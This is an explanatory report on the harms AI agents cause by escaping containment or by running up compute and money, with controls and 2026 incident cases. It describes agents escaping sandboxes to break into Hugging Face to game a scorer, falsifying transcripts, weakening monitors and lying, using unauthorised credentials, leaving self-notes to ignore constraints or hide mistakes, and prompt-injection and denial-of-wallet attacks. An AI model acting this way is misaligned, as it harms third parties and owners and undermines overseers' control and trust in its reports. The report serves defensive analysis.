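# Which harms AI agent safety controls should target: containment, resource use, or both

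## What AI agents can harm and what kinds of control exist

An *AI agent* is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. Similarly, *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes a generative model plus software that gives it tools for "a range of discretionary actions". Businesses and individuals use agents to write and repair software, answer customers, process documents and keep calendars.

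An AI agent can do harm by reaching systems or data it should not touch, or by using up computing power, money or service capacity that nobody meant to give it. Whoever sets up an agent has to decide how much effort to put into guarding against each kind of harm.

### How an agent works

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model plans. The harness is ordinary software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. The scaffold gives the model access to particular tools, such as a web browser, a file editor or a company's billing system. Many tools need credentials, the passwords and keys that programs use to log in to one another, and an agent that holds a key can do whatever the key allows.

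Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines its instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request into a single prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool, for instance to run a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends everything back. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool request. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats the harness as a natural control point because the model never touches a file directly.

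Each pass costs money. Providers measure model use, and usually bill for it, in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Because the harness resends the whole history at each step, the input keeps growing. If the opening prompt has *p* tokens and each step adds *a* more, then *n* steps send about *np* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. With an opening prompt of 10,000 tokens and 2,000 added per step, ten steps send 190,000 tokens and a hundred steps send 10.9 million, about 57 times as many.

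Two things reduce this cost. When the history nears the longest input a model can take, the harness replaces it with a summary. Providers also keep the computation for text they have already processed, and charge roughly a tenth of the normal rate for reading it again. Even so, re-reading accounted for 59.5% of the cost in *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Codex and Claude Code in their daily work. The model's own output accounted for 11.2%. The typical step re-read some 119,000 tokens of history, took in 875 new ones and produced 214. At a tenth of the price, those 119,000 tokens still cost as much as 11,900 new input tokens.

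At list prices, a step in these sessions cost $0.11 on average. The median session cost $0.61, the mean was $9.70, and one session in a hundred cost more than $178. The developers were mostly researchers, so the amounts may differ in other workplaces. The spread is more useful than the amounts because it means that a very long session in which nothing went wrong can cost nearly three hundred times the median.

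### One bug fix

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a company's code. The agent reads the error message, opens the files that seem relevant, runs the test, edits a few lines and runs the test again.

One of those files may hold the password to a database. Once the agent opens it, the password becomes part of the prompt and is sent to the model provider, which the company may well have accepted. The agent could then also send the password out in a web request, a public bug report or code that it publishes, or through an add-on tool that somebody else runs. Bolin explains that Codex's isolation covers only its own tool for running commands, and add-on tools from outside servers have to enforce their own guardrails. Moving data out of where it was meant to stay is called *exfiltration*, whether or not anyone intended it.

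If the test keeps failing, the cost grows as the agent reopens the same files, tries another edit and reruns the test, with a longer prompt each time. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models from 2025 attempt 500 real software issues, four times each. In the most expensive runs on a given issue, the agents repeated views and edits of the same files far more, but they did not succeed more often than in runs of moderate cost. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used thirty times as many tokens as another.

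In the same study, models generally used more tokens on 100 issues that none of them solved than on the issues all of them solved. GPT-5 used under half a million extra tokens, and Kimi-K2 used about two million. Bai and colleagues suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognise a hopeless task and stop. Newer models may give up sooner, but the loop that makes persistence expensive is still the same. If every test run also starts a rented machine or calls a paid service, those charges are added to the bill and may exceed the cost of the tokens.

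### Containment harm and resource harm

*Containment harm* is harm an agent causes by accessing, changing or sending out something without authorisation. For example, an agent might delete a live customer database while clearing test data, or email a salary list to a stranger. One way this can happen is *escape*, where an agent acts outside the computing environment it was meant to stay in.

*Resource harm* occurs when an agent uses more compute, money, API calls (requests one program makes to another) or service capacity than its owner or a third party intended. An agent might retry a failing job all weekend at its owner's expense, or send another company's server so many requests that the company's customers cannot use it.

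A single action can cause containment harm by crossing a boundary, while resource harm may involve no forbidden action. The developer wanted the agent to be able to rerun the test, and only the total number of reruns was a problem. A check that looks at actions one at a time can therefore approve every step of a session whose total resource use is ruinous.

Containment failures and excessive resource use can also lead to each other. An agent that finds a credential nobody meant it to have and uses it to rent machines has breached containment and misused resources at the same time. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries describe a longer hypothetical chain. A small flaw makes a group of agents replan and hand tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. In that degraded state,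 one agent picks a malicious tool, which injects instructions and enables access to sensitive data.

### Three causes

The simplest cause of harm is a mistake. The agent misreads a vague request, invents a fact and acts on it, or gets stuck in a loop. For example, an agent told to clean up old files might delete the wrong folder, or one told to make a test pass might keep trying the same three edits until somebody notices.

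An agent may also knowingly exceed its instructions. "Knowingly" here means that the limit was in its instructions or in text it had read, and the agent went past it anyway in pursuit of its task. The word implies nothing about an inner life. The six agencies warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to reach their objectives. In the bug fix, an agent might change the live settings it was told to leave alone because the test then passes, or carry on after being told to stop at five attempts. Such cases are not always clearly distinct from honest error. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates to avoid restarts. That agent has found a loophole in its goal, but whether it has broken an instruction depends on what else its owner wrote down.

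Finally, an outsider may steer the agent. In *prompt injection*, an outsider places text in material the agent reads to make it follow the outsider's instructions. The Frontier Model Forum describes an email whose hidden instructions direct the recipient's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. Outsiders can also target resources. The six agencies list "sponge" attacks, which make a system use compute, memory or API calls until its capacity runs out.

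NIST draws a similar line between hostile data and the behaviour of a model that nobody has compromised. The cause of a harm matters most for remedies that work through the model. A clearer request will prevent some mistakes, but it does much less against an attacker whose text competes with it in the same prompt. Limits outside the model apply whatever the cause, so an agent with no means of sending email cannot forward the inbox, whether by mistake or because of an attack. The cause still affects how strong the limit must be because, unlike an agent stuck in a loop, an attacker looks for gaps.

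### Four kinds of control

Reid and colleagues distinguish prevention controls, which interrupt the events that lead to a failure, from recovery controls, which detect a failure under way and limit its consequences. Of sandboxes, permissions, quotas and monitoring, some serve prevention, some serve recovery, and some serve both.

A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. It prevents harm to anything outside the environment, but for anything inside, it only limits how far the damage spreads. Sandboxes usually come with an *egress rule*, which specifies the outside addresses a system may send data to. For example, the rule could allow the bug-fixing agent to download packages from one approved site and contact nothing else. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the same prompt injection may have little effect on a tightly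 sandboxed agent with few tools, but lead to data theft from an agent with broad access to files and stored credentials.

A *permission* authorizes an agent to use a given tool, account or piece of data, and withholding it prevents that use. Permissions are needed even where a sandbox is sound, because an agent that sends email must be able to reach outside the sandbox to do so. The usual guide is *least privilege*, the principle of granting only the access a task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that has broad write access to the file system so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clear the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow both. Least privilege is older than AI agents, and *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues,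 2026) reports wide agreement among those who answered NIST that basic security principles remain relevant to agents but need adapting. One difficulty is that an agent's needs change during a task, so access that was right at the start may soon be too broad.

A *quota* is a technical limit on how much of a resource an agent can use, in total or per unit of time. It bounds the loss but does not prevent waste below that limit. A *hard cap* is a spending or usage limit that blocks further use once an agent reaches it. A *budget alert* is a message that spending has passed a threshold. It does not stop the spending, which can continue overnight while the alert goes unread. People easily confuse hard caps and budget alerts when they set up an account.

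*Monitoring* means recording and reviewing what an agent does, by people or software, to detect harm and intervene. It acts on the agent's behaviour, and it limits harm only if a person or program can stop the agent in time. A later notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) accordingly lists ways to interrupt an agent alongside live observation, alerts and logs. Stopping an agent in time can be difficult because agents can work faster than people can watch, and a single email can leak a file irreversibly. Runaway spending builds up over many steps, which leaves more time to react.

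### Containment, resource use, or both

Controls can be designed around containment, resource use, or both, but covering both has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that narrowing what an agent may do can make it less useful. Each limit also takes time to set and maintain. If controls built for one harm also reduced the other, it would make sense to concentrate on those.

Containment and spending controls are mostly not substitutes for each other. A sandbox without a network connection keeps the company's code inside, but in a design like that of Codex, the harness calls the model from outside the sandbox, so the charges continue. The average step in the *TraceLab* sessions cost eleven cents, and a single step can send off a password, so no spending cap that leaves room for useful work would prevent the leak. Some controls help with both harms. Refusing an agent permission to rent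 cloud machines protects both money and data, and a log that shows the same command a hundred times is useful in either case.

Organisations have largely worked on containment and resource use separately. The guidance from the six security agencies treats privileges as a separate risk category, but covers resource exhaustion only in a short passage under "structural risks" and a brief recommendation on rate limits. A different profession, FinOps, manages what an organisation spends on technology and what it gets in return. Its professional body, the FinOps Foundation, counts security among the roles "not directly involved in the practice of FinOps", though it adds that the two may need to coordinate. The foundation's *Intersecting Disciplines* includes security among the functions that cost teams should work with.

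Cost teams now routinely manage AI spending. In the Linux Foundation's *State of FinOps Survey* (2026), 98% of 1,192 respondents did so, up from 31% two years earlier. A sudden jump in an agent's token use may therefore reach a cost team first, as a budget matter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners regard unusual performance as a possible sign that someone has compromised the agent, so they would want the security team to see the jump too.

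## Identifying harms from an agent going where it should not

An agent can cause containment harm by leaving its assigned environment, entering someone else's systems, taking data or sending it out, and changing or deleting things. These harms differ in who gets hurt and whether anyone can repair the damage.

An agent may leave its environment without hurting anyone. The owner can shut the agent down, close the gap and rebuild whatever the agent touched, but will lose staff time and work. The owner also has to work out what the agent did while it was outside, which can take far longer than the repair.

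An agent that enters another organisation's systems harms people who never chose to run it. They can replace their passwords and rebuild their servers. They also have to pay for an investigation, even if the agent did nothing after getting in, because they can't know that without checking.

Leaked data is harder to put right. A company can replace a password in minutes, but some data, such as a patient's medical history, is irreplaceable, and nobody can prove that every copy of a file is gone. The harm often falls on the people the data describes, such as customers, rather than on the agent's owner. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a security test of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in which testers sent an email containing instructions for the agent and extracted sensitive information without the user's knowledge.

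Whether people can undo a change or deletion depends mostly on what they saved beforehand. Ezell and colleagues also mention an agent that made unintended changes to a user's computer and left it unusable. Reinstalling the system repairs the computer, but the user recovers only the files they had backed up. Small changes can do more damage than large ones because people notice a broken computer quickly but may rely on an altered figure in a database for months.

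### The Hugging Face intrusion

One incident in July 2026 involved all of these harms. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, with weaker safeguards than those on the versions its customers use. Without being told to, the models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

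At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one, obtained some private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. Some agents took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data. In a statement quoted by Scientific American, Hugging Face described the loss as "several credentials" and "a limited set of internal datasets". The company had found no evidence that its public models had changed, but was still checking whether the intrusion affected customers or partners. Other developers download those models and build on them, so the effects of tampering with them could have spread much further than those of the theft.

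An agent also took control of part of a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company. The agent looked for answers to its test and found nothing useful.

On 4 July, heavy agent activity took down an internal software service at OpenAI. This was a resource harm and also a sign that the agents were outside their bounds. Agents later gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or on its products.

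OpenAI also let three outsiders investigate: two from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models, and one from the safety research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

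Many of those agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents wanted to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They thought it would check how they had obtained an answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, and the intrusion did not improve their scores.

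The coding agents that Bai and colleagues studied ran up larger bills when they persisted with unsolvable problems. In July, agents with weaker safeguards and a way out of their environment persisted by breaking into another company. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway, so they knowingly exceeded their instructions. Others read the board and declined to join.

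OpenAI responded by locking away the research model and pausing part of its training of models intended for release. As of late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company began building more isolated sandboxes and restricting internet access from them. It now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. If a severe alert goes off, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also expanding training that rewards a model for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. These changes address both why the agents left their sandboxes and how they did it.

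### A health portal and a dormant wiki

The other two well-known incidents of 2026 did less damage. On 18 June, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached the records of individual patients or clients, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

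If that finding is right, the incident harmed the government rather than patients. Officials cannot take back what the model read, but statistics are much less sensitive than personal health records. Officials still had to investigate, and the Australian prime minister publicly criticised how OpenAI handled the matter. The company did not notify the responsible agency until 10 September. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that show delays within the government too.

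The wiki incident involved no secret information. DSEwiki is a site for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. In May, OpenAI agents working on timed research tasks began posting there, although OpenAI had intended them only to read from the internet. They used the site as a message board and kept posting after its administrator started deleting their pages, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* puts the total at roughly 18,000 posts, while the researchers who uncovered the incident counted about 17,000.

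A wiki keeps old versions of its pages, so people can reverse almost any edit. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the researchers rebuilt the deleted posts from the edit history. But a volunteer or small site owner with no connection to the agents has to clean up. At ten seconds each, deleting 18,000 posts by hand would take 50 hours. OpenAI now calls this kind of posting "agent spam".

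This kind of harm can also fall outside formal reporting rules. OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. As The Next Web points out, thousands of posts on a disused wiki do not fit neatly into any of those categories. Even where the code applies, the reports go to regulators, not the public.

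### OpenAI's disclosure page

After the researchers published their findings on the wiki, OpenAI promised a standard way of reporting such behaviour. It released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with six cases. OpenAI uses *misalignment* to mean that a model pursues aims or takes actions its developer did not want. The page had grown to 19 cases by 16 October, when Forlini (2026) reviewed it in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

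*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) summarises the first six cases, and not all of them are containment harms. In two, models left notes for their future selves, one telling itself to disregard its usual constraints and the other to conceal mistakes. In another, a model made up a source for an answer. At least three of the six involved crossing a boundary. In one, a model used exposed credentials without authorisation and then invented the earnings figures it had failed to find. In another, agents exchanged messages through an internal software store. In the last, agents uploaded files to public websites after being told to work only with local ones.

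OpenAI labelled two of the October additions "critical". In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, without permission, from a government website that OpenAI has not named. In the other, a model looking up public data went on to access and change live systems. The same batch included a payment a model made with somebody else's cryptocurrency.

In response to the government website case and others, OpenAI says it has blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation. It has also extended its monitoring to all evaluations and all reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for successful attempts. The block protects outsiders more broadly because it does not depend on recognising which of a model's requests are harmful.

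Alongside the published cases, OpenAI had notified dozens of outside parties by late September, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). It started with those whose security controls its models may have bypassed or whose services they had impaired. OpenAI also found 53 instances in which agents had posted images from users to image-hosting sites. The links were not publicly listed, and the hosting companies have removed most of the images, though anyone who had already saved a copy could still have it.

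### METR's catalogue

A single developer's page cannot show whether other companies' agents behave similarly. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers several developers and listed 44 incidents in June 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion. In each, an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention.

METR found 18 of these incidents in its own tests of models that companies had shared with it. Another 21 came from system cards, the reports that Anthropic publishes with its Claude models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Companies supplied the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

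The catalogue grades each incident for *overreach*, how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and *deception*, the steps it took to avoid detection or hide what it had done. Both scales have four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. At the lowest level, the agent stays within the bounds of the task. At higher levels, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and at the top it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to rank incidents within each level. Seven of the incidents come from that model's own system card, so the rankings within levels deserve some caution.

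Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. Containment harm is harder to repair in such cases because the owner may not know it has occurred.

None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every incident if anyone had used it. Later findings are less reassuring. In August, METR examined the Hugging Face transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. SecurityWeek has since reported two incidents in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken monitoring, and one of those agents then gave a false answer about it.

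### What the records leave out

These collections depend on what companies notice and choose to reveal. OpenAI's framework is voluntary, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. The large share of Anthropic cases in METR's catalogue may mean only that Anthropic publishes more detail. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

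The dates also reflect how OpenAI searched. Most of its 19 cases happened in May or June, but OpenAI has been reviewing its records month by month, backwards from the July intrusion, so earlier months may show fewer cases because their review is unfinished. The company also told ITPro that it prioritizes cases by the type and severity of their effect on third parties, so minor harms, such as unwanted posts on a small website, are likely to surface late.

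These records leave a larger gap for ordinary businesses that run agents. METR collects only cases of deliberate overreach, and OpenAI's page covers only misalignment, so neither is a good guide to accidental mistakes or attacks by outsiders. The Copilot test and the ruined computer would probably not qualify for either list. An organisation whose agent reads email from strangers has reason to worry about prompt injection, even if it rarely appears in these records.

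The records also mix tests with real use. The Hugging Face, Medicare and wiki incidents all came from OpenAI's research, while METR believes that most of its 24 public cases occurred during real use. A test may give a model fewer safeguards and a harder task than it would have in an office. But an agent in an office may have live customer data and working credentials from the start, so it could do serious harm without escaping.

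The totals also count different things. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which everyone counts as one incident. One of OpenAI's 19 cases covers notes that a model left on 27 separate occasions. In its own tests, METR found more than 100 successful solutions that it considered cheating, but it catalogued only the most interesting. Dividing any of these totals by the number of agents in use would therefore not give a valid measure of risk.

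In the July tests, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and 1,200 of them, roughly 1% to 6%, used the message board. That share comes from one unusual test, and the results depended heavily on the setup. When OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with ChatGPT's instructions and harness, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. To estimate the risk from its own agent, an organisation would need to record both the tasks that go well and those that do not.

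## Identifying harms from an agent using too much compute or money

An agent can use up model tokens, cloud machines, paid outside services, storage space and the capacity of other people's websites. The owner pays for most of this. Token charges end when the agent stops, but charges for a rented machine continue until somebody switches it off, possibly weeks later. A paid service, such as a credit check, may cost far more per request than the model step that called it. Storage is cheap, but when it runs out, every program that shares the disk or mailbox can fail.

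An agent can harm other people by overloading their websites. In July, agents took down an internal service at OpenAI through heavy activity, and a volunteer's site has much less spare capacity. The site's operator pays to serve each page the agent requests, but the agent's owner may not notice the problem because the requests cost the owner almost nothing.

### How spending grows

Retries are the simplest way for costs to grow. When a tool fails and the agent tries again, the harness resends the failed attempts along with everything else, so each retry tends to cost more than the one before.

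Retries can also multiply, because ordinary software often repeats failed requests automatically. If a tool tries three times before it reports an error, and the harness calls the tool three times for each of the agent's three attempts, one broken record leads to 27 requests, though the agent might report only three.

Retrying makes sense when the problem is temporary, such as a busy server. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the agent needs 1/*s* attempts on average, which is two when *s* is 1/2 and twenty when *s* is 1/20. On an impossible task *s* is zero, so retrying until success would never end. Early agents often got stuck this way. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), one agent ended more than half of its uncompleted tasks in a repetitive loop. Models are much better now, but the Hugging Face intrusion also began with agents that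 would not give up on impossible tasks.

Two agents can get stuck replying to each other even if neither would get stuck alone. Each reply gives the other agent a new message to answer, and polite follow-up questions prolong the exchange. Each message also lengthens the history that both agents have to read.

Some agents can start other agents to do part of the work. If each agent starts *b* more for *d* generations, the total number of agents is 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*. If each starts three more, four generations make 121 agents and five make 364. Each agent has its own prompt and tools and can get stuck in its own loop. Limiting each agent's spending therefore limits total spending only if the number of agents is also limited.

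An agent may keep spending when it has nothing left to do. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to a user's files, messages and other tools. By default, OpenClaw runs its agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention. Even if nothing ever does, that is at least 48 calls to the model a day, each with the agent's instruction files in the prompt.

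Input length affects all of these. Bai and colleagues found that coding agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, mainly because the agents kept re-reading what they had gathered. They also tracked the costs of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, step by step. Re-reading added a steady, slowly rising cost, and the cost jumped when the agent brought in something new, such as a long file or test results. A command that prints an enormous log therefore adds to the cost when the agent first reads the log and again, at a discount, in every later step.

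### How much the same task can cost

To recognise excessive spending, an owner needs some idea of what is normal. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, had the model Kimi K3 fix five real software bugs across 2,700 runs, while varying the task description and how hard the model reasoned. The cost of runs with identical instructions typically varied by a factor of 1.34, so if a run usually costs a dollar, about two-thirds of runs will cost between 75 cents and $1.34.

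This nearly agrees with the results of Bai and colleagues, whose most expensive run out of four cost about twice as much as the cheapest. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a factor of 1.34 means that the most expensive of four runs will typically cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest. The studies differ more in their extremes. Bai and colleagues saw thirtyfold differences, but their 500 issues included many that models could not solve. Kimi K3 fixed four of Smékal's five bugs at least 98% of the time, so it had few tasks it could not solve to waste money on.

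Better instructions lowered the average cost but did not make it more predictable. When Smékal cut a full specification down to a short statement of what a user wants, the cost rose by 29.7% on average and by 115% on one bug. Concrete examples of what the repaired program must do saved the most steps. At the lowest reasoning setting, pasting in the failed test's output was the cheapest realistic option for four of the five bugs. The reasoning setting affected cost more than the instructions did, and raising it from lowest to highest increased the typical cost of a run from 12 cents to 56 cents.

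The breakdown of costs also varies. The model's output accounted for 51% of the cost in Smékal's runs, but 11% in the *TraceLab* sessions. Smékal warns that the split depends on a provider's prices and on how much of the input is already cached. An organisation that wants to cut its bill should check its own records first, because shortening inputs would have saved a lot in one of these settings and rather little in the other.

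Asking an agent to estimate its token use in advance does not work well. Bai and colleagues had eight models inspect each task before starting and estimate how many tokens it would take. The best correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, so even the best estimates accounted for only about 15% of the variation. All the models guessed too low. Two older ones, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task itself.

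Engineers' estimates of how long an issue would take to fix were also a weak guide to token use. Of the issues that they expected to fix within 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average issue that they expected to take over an hour. An agent can use many tokens on a task that is easy for a person who knows where to look, because the agent has to search.

A cheap trial run was more informative. Smékal used four of the bugs to learn how settings affect cost, then ran the agent once on the fifth, for 11 cents, and predicted what that bug would cost under other descriptions and reasoning settings. The typical error was 36%, compared with 161% without the trial. Smékal still had to multiply the prediction by 1.9 to cover the actual cost in nine settings out of ten. Ten trial runs reduced the multiplier only to 1.7.

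An agent that costs twice its estimate may therefore be working normally. The largest bills are of a different order.

### An accounting agent and a broken record

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's cyber security firm Mandiant, describes the fastest of these cases, which Churchill (2026) retells in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A global financial services company used an agent to find and reconcile discrepancies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and its tool for formatting the record failed. The agent, which nobody had attacked, kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour and running up about $50,000 in cloud charges.

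Those figures work out to about $3.30 per call, roughly thirty times the average cost of a step in the *TraceLab* sessions, which suggests very long inputs or an expensive outside service. The agent was making more than four calls a second and spending over $800 a minute. An alert set at $1,000 could have gone off in the second minute, but only if the billing data arrived almost immediately, and someone would still have had to be there to stop the agent.

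The company had no limit that would stop the agent before its next paid call. Churchill also argues that the agent should have stopped and asked for help when the formatting tool failed. Either measure would have worked, but the limit does not depend on the model detecting that it is stuck.

The agent could read and write to the company's billing databases, and its attempts disrupted live transactions as well as wasting money. If it had only had permission to read the accounts and propose corrections, it could have wasted just as much money but could not have changed the accounts.

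Testers could easily have found out how the agent would respond to a corrupted record by giving it one in a test copy of the accounts. Churchill claims that no amount of adversarial testing would have revealed the fault, since there was no adversary, but this is true of tests that only imitate attackers.

### Amazon's author-matching project

Amazon lost far more money over a longer period. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Contends With Unplanned Overspending on AI*, which relays a Financial Times report of 30 July 2026, the company spent $1.8 million on using Claude Sonnet to match author details with product listings. The project failed after running 860% over budget, and the overspending went undetected for five months.

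Going 860% over budget means spending 9.6 times the budget, so Amazon had budgeted a little under $190,000. If the spending was even, it came to about $12,000 a day, and an automatic stop at the budget would have ended the project after about sixteen days. A company of Amazon's size can easily miss $12,000 a day, which may be why nobody acted for five months.

The cause is much less clear than in the accounting case. The project compared records, though some headlines call it a coding job, and none of the reports describes a loop. A program that made one ordinary model call per listing could produce the same bill over a very large number of listings, without any agent going wrong. TechSpot's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* (2026) reports that Amazon's engineers contrasted such errors with those in older systems, which were "trivially cheap". Inefficient use of a model wastes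 tokens that somebody has to pay for, while an inefficient database query wastes a little electricity.

OODA Loop's *Amazon finds cases of AI causing runaway spending on tech projects*, which quotes the Financial Times article, attributes the costs to a lack of controls and says engineers were building "automated" guardrails for future projects. Constantin (2026) argues in *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs* that batch pricing, caching and access to cheaper models, all sold by Amazon's own cloud business, would have caught the problem. They would have reduced the overspend, but even at half the price the project would have cost nearly five times its budget, and lower prices don't help anyone notice that a project is failing.

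Two other Amazon projects overspent, a financial auditing tool by $541,000 and a system meant to speed up deliveries by $134,000. All of these figures come from people who spoke to the Financial Times about an internal meeting, so the many articles that repeat them are not independent confirmation. TechRadar's headline, *Amazon admits it accidentally shelled out $1.8 million for Claude*, overstates what the company said. In its statement, Amazon called the cases "small, isolated examples" and neither confirmed nor disputed the sums.

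### A wallet that refilled itself

The smallest of these cases may be the most familiar to people who pay for their own agents. Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, discovered that a weekend of coding with an agent had cost him $1,000. He had set up a prepaid token balance that charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out (Lichtenberg, 2026, *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*).

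A prepaid balance is normally a hard cap, because the agent stops when the money runs out. Automatic refilling removed that cap, though there still appeared to be one. Many of Maxio's employees have spending limits and need approval to exceed them, but Jenkins had exempted himself.

Jenkins blamed the agent's mistakes, his choice of expensive models and his own habit of encouraging the agent until it had built something he did not want. These causes make the $1,000 hard to classify. He approved each turn but regretted the total, and a check for repeated commands would have flagged little.

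### Loops and storage in a laboratory

Companies that lose money to their agents rarely publish what the agents were doing at the time. *Agents of Chaos* gives more detail, though about much smaller losses. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents misbehave on isolated machines. The agents had email and chat accounts and could run any command and edit their own instructions, so they had fewer restrictions than most businesses would impose.

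In one set of tests, a person who did not own the agents tried four times to get them into an endless loop. The first time, an agent checked some files for about three minutes and sensibly stopped. The second time, an agent set up two background programs that would run forever and reported that it had finished. When asked what would happen if there were more such programs, it correctly warned that they would waste resources, but it left the existing ones running and offered to build a bigger version.

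In the third attempt, one agent mistook its own messages for those of a twin for about six minutes. In the fourth, two agents talked to each other for at least nine days. They started a project of their own to create rules for coordinating with each other, and one of them scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

The nine-day conversation used about 60,000 tokens, around half as many as the typical step in the *TraceLab* sessions re-read. The accounting agent spent $50,000 in less than an hour. Estimating a loop's cost requires knowing how fast it runs and what each step costs, as well as how long it lasts. The background programs seem more serious, because a person who closes the chat may not know they exist. Shapira and colleagues conclude that all four attempts used a disproportionate amount of computing, which seems harsh on the first.

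The researchers got the idea for these tests from a false alarm. Two agents had been replying to each other at length, and their owner panicked and shut one down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages.

Another test concerned storage. A researcher who owned neither of two agents asked them to remember their conversations. Each agent created a file that grew with every exchange, and neither told its owner. The researcher also sent ten emails with attachments of about ten megabytes each, after which the owner confirmed that the mail server was no longer working properly. This result is mostly about the server, because one that fails after 100 megabytes would have failed without an agent. The growing file is a problem more particular to agents. Text takes up little disk space, but if an agent keeps reading the file back into its prompt, everything it remembers about a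 stranger makes its work more expensive.

### Denial of wallet

In both sets of tests, someone with no authority over an agent was able to use its owner's resources. Doing this deliberately to run up the owner's bill is a *denial-of-wallet* attack. The name comes from denial of service, in which an attacker overloads a system until it stops working. In a denial-of-wallet attack, the system keeps working and the harm is the money its owner has to pay. *Agentic Resource Exhaustion* (2026), an article by the software vendor InstaTunnel, applies the term to attacks that trap agents in loops of reasoning and paid calls.

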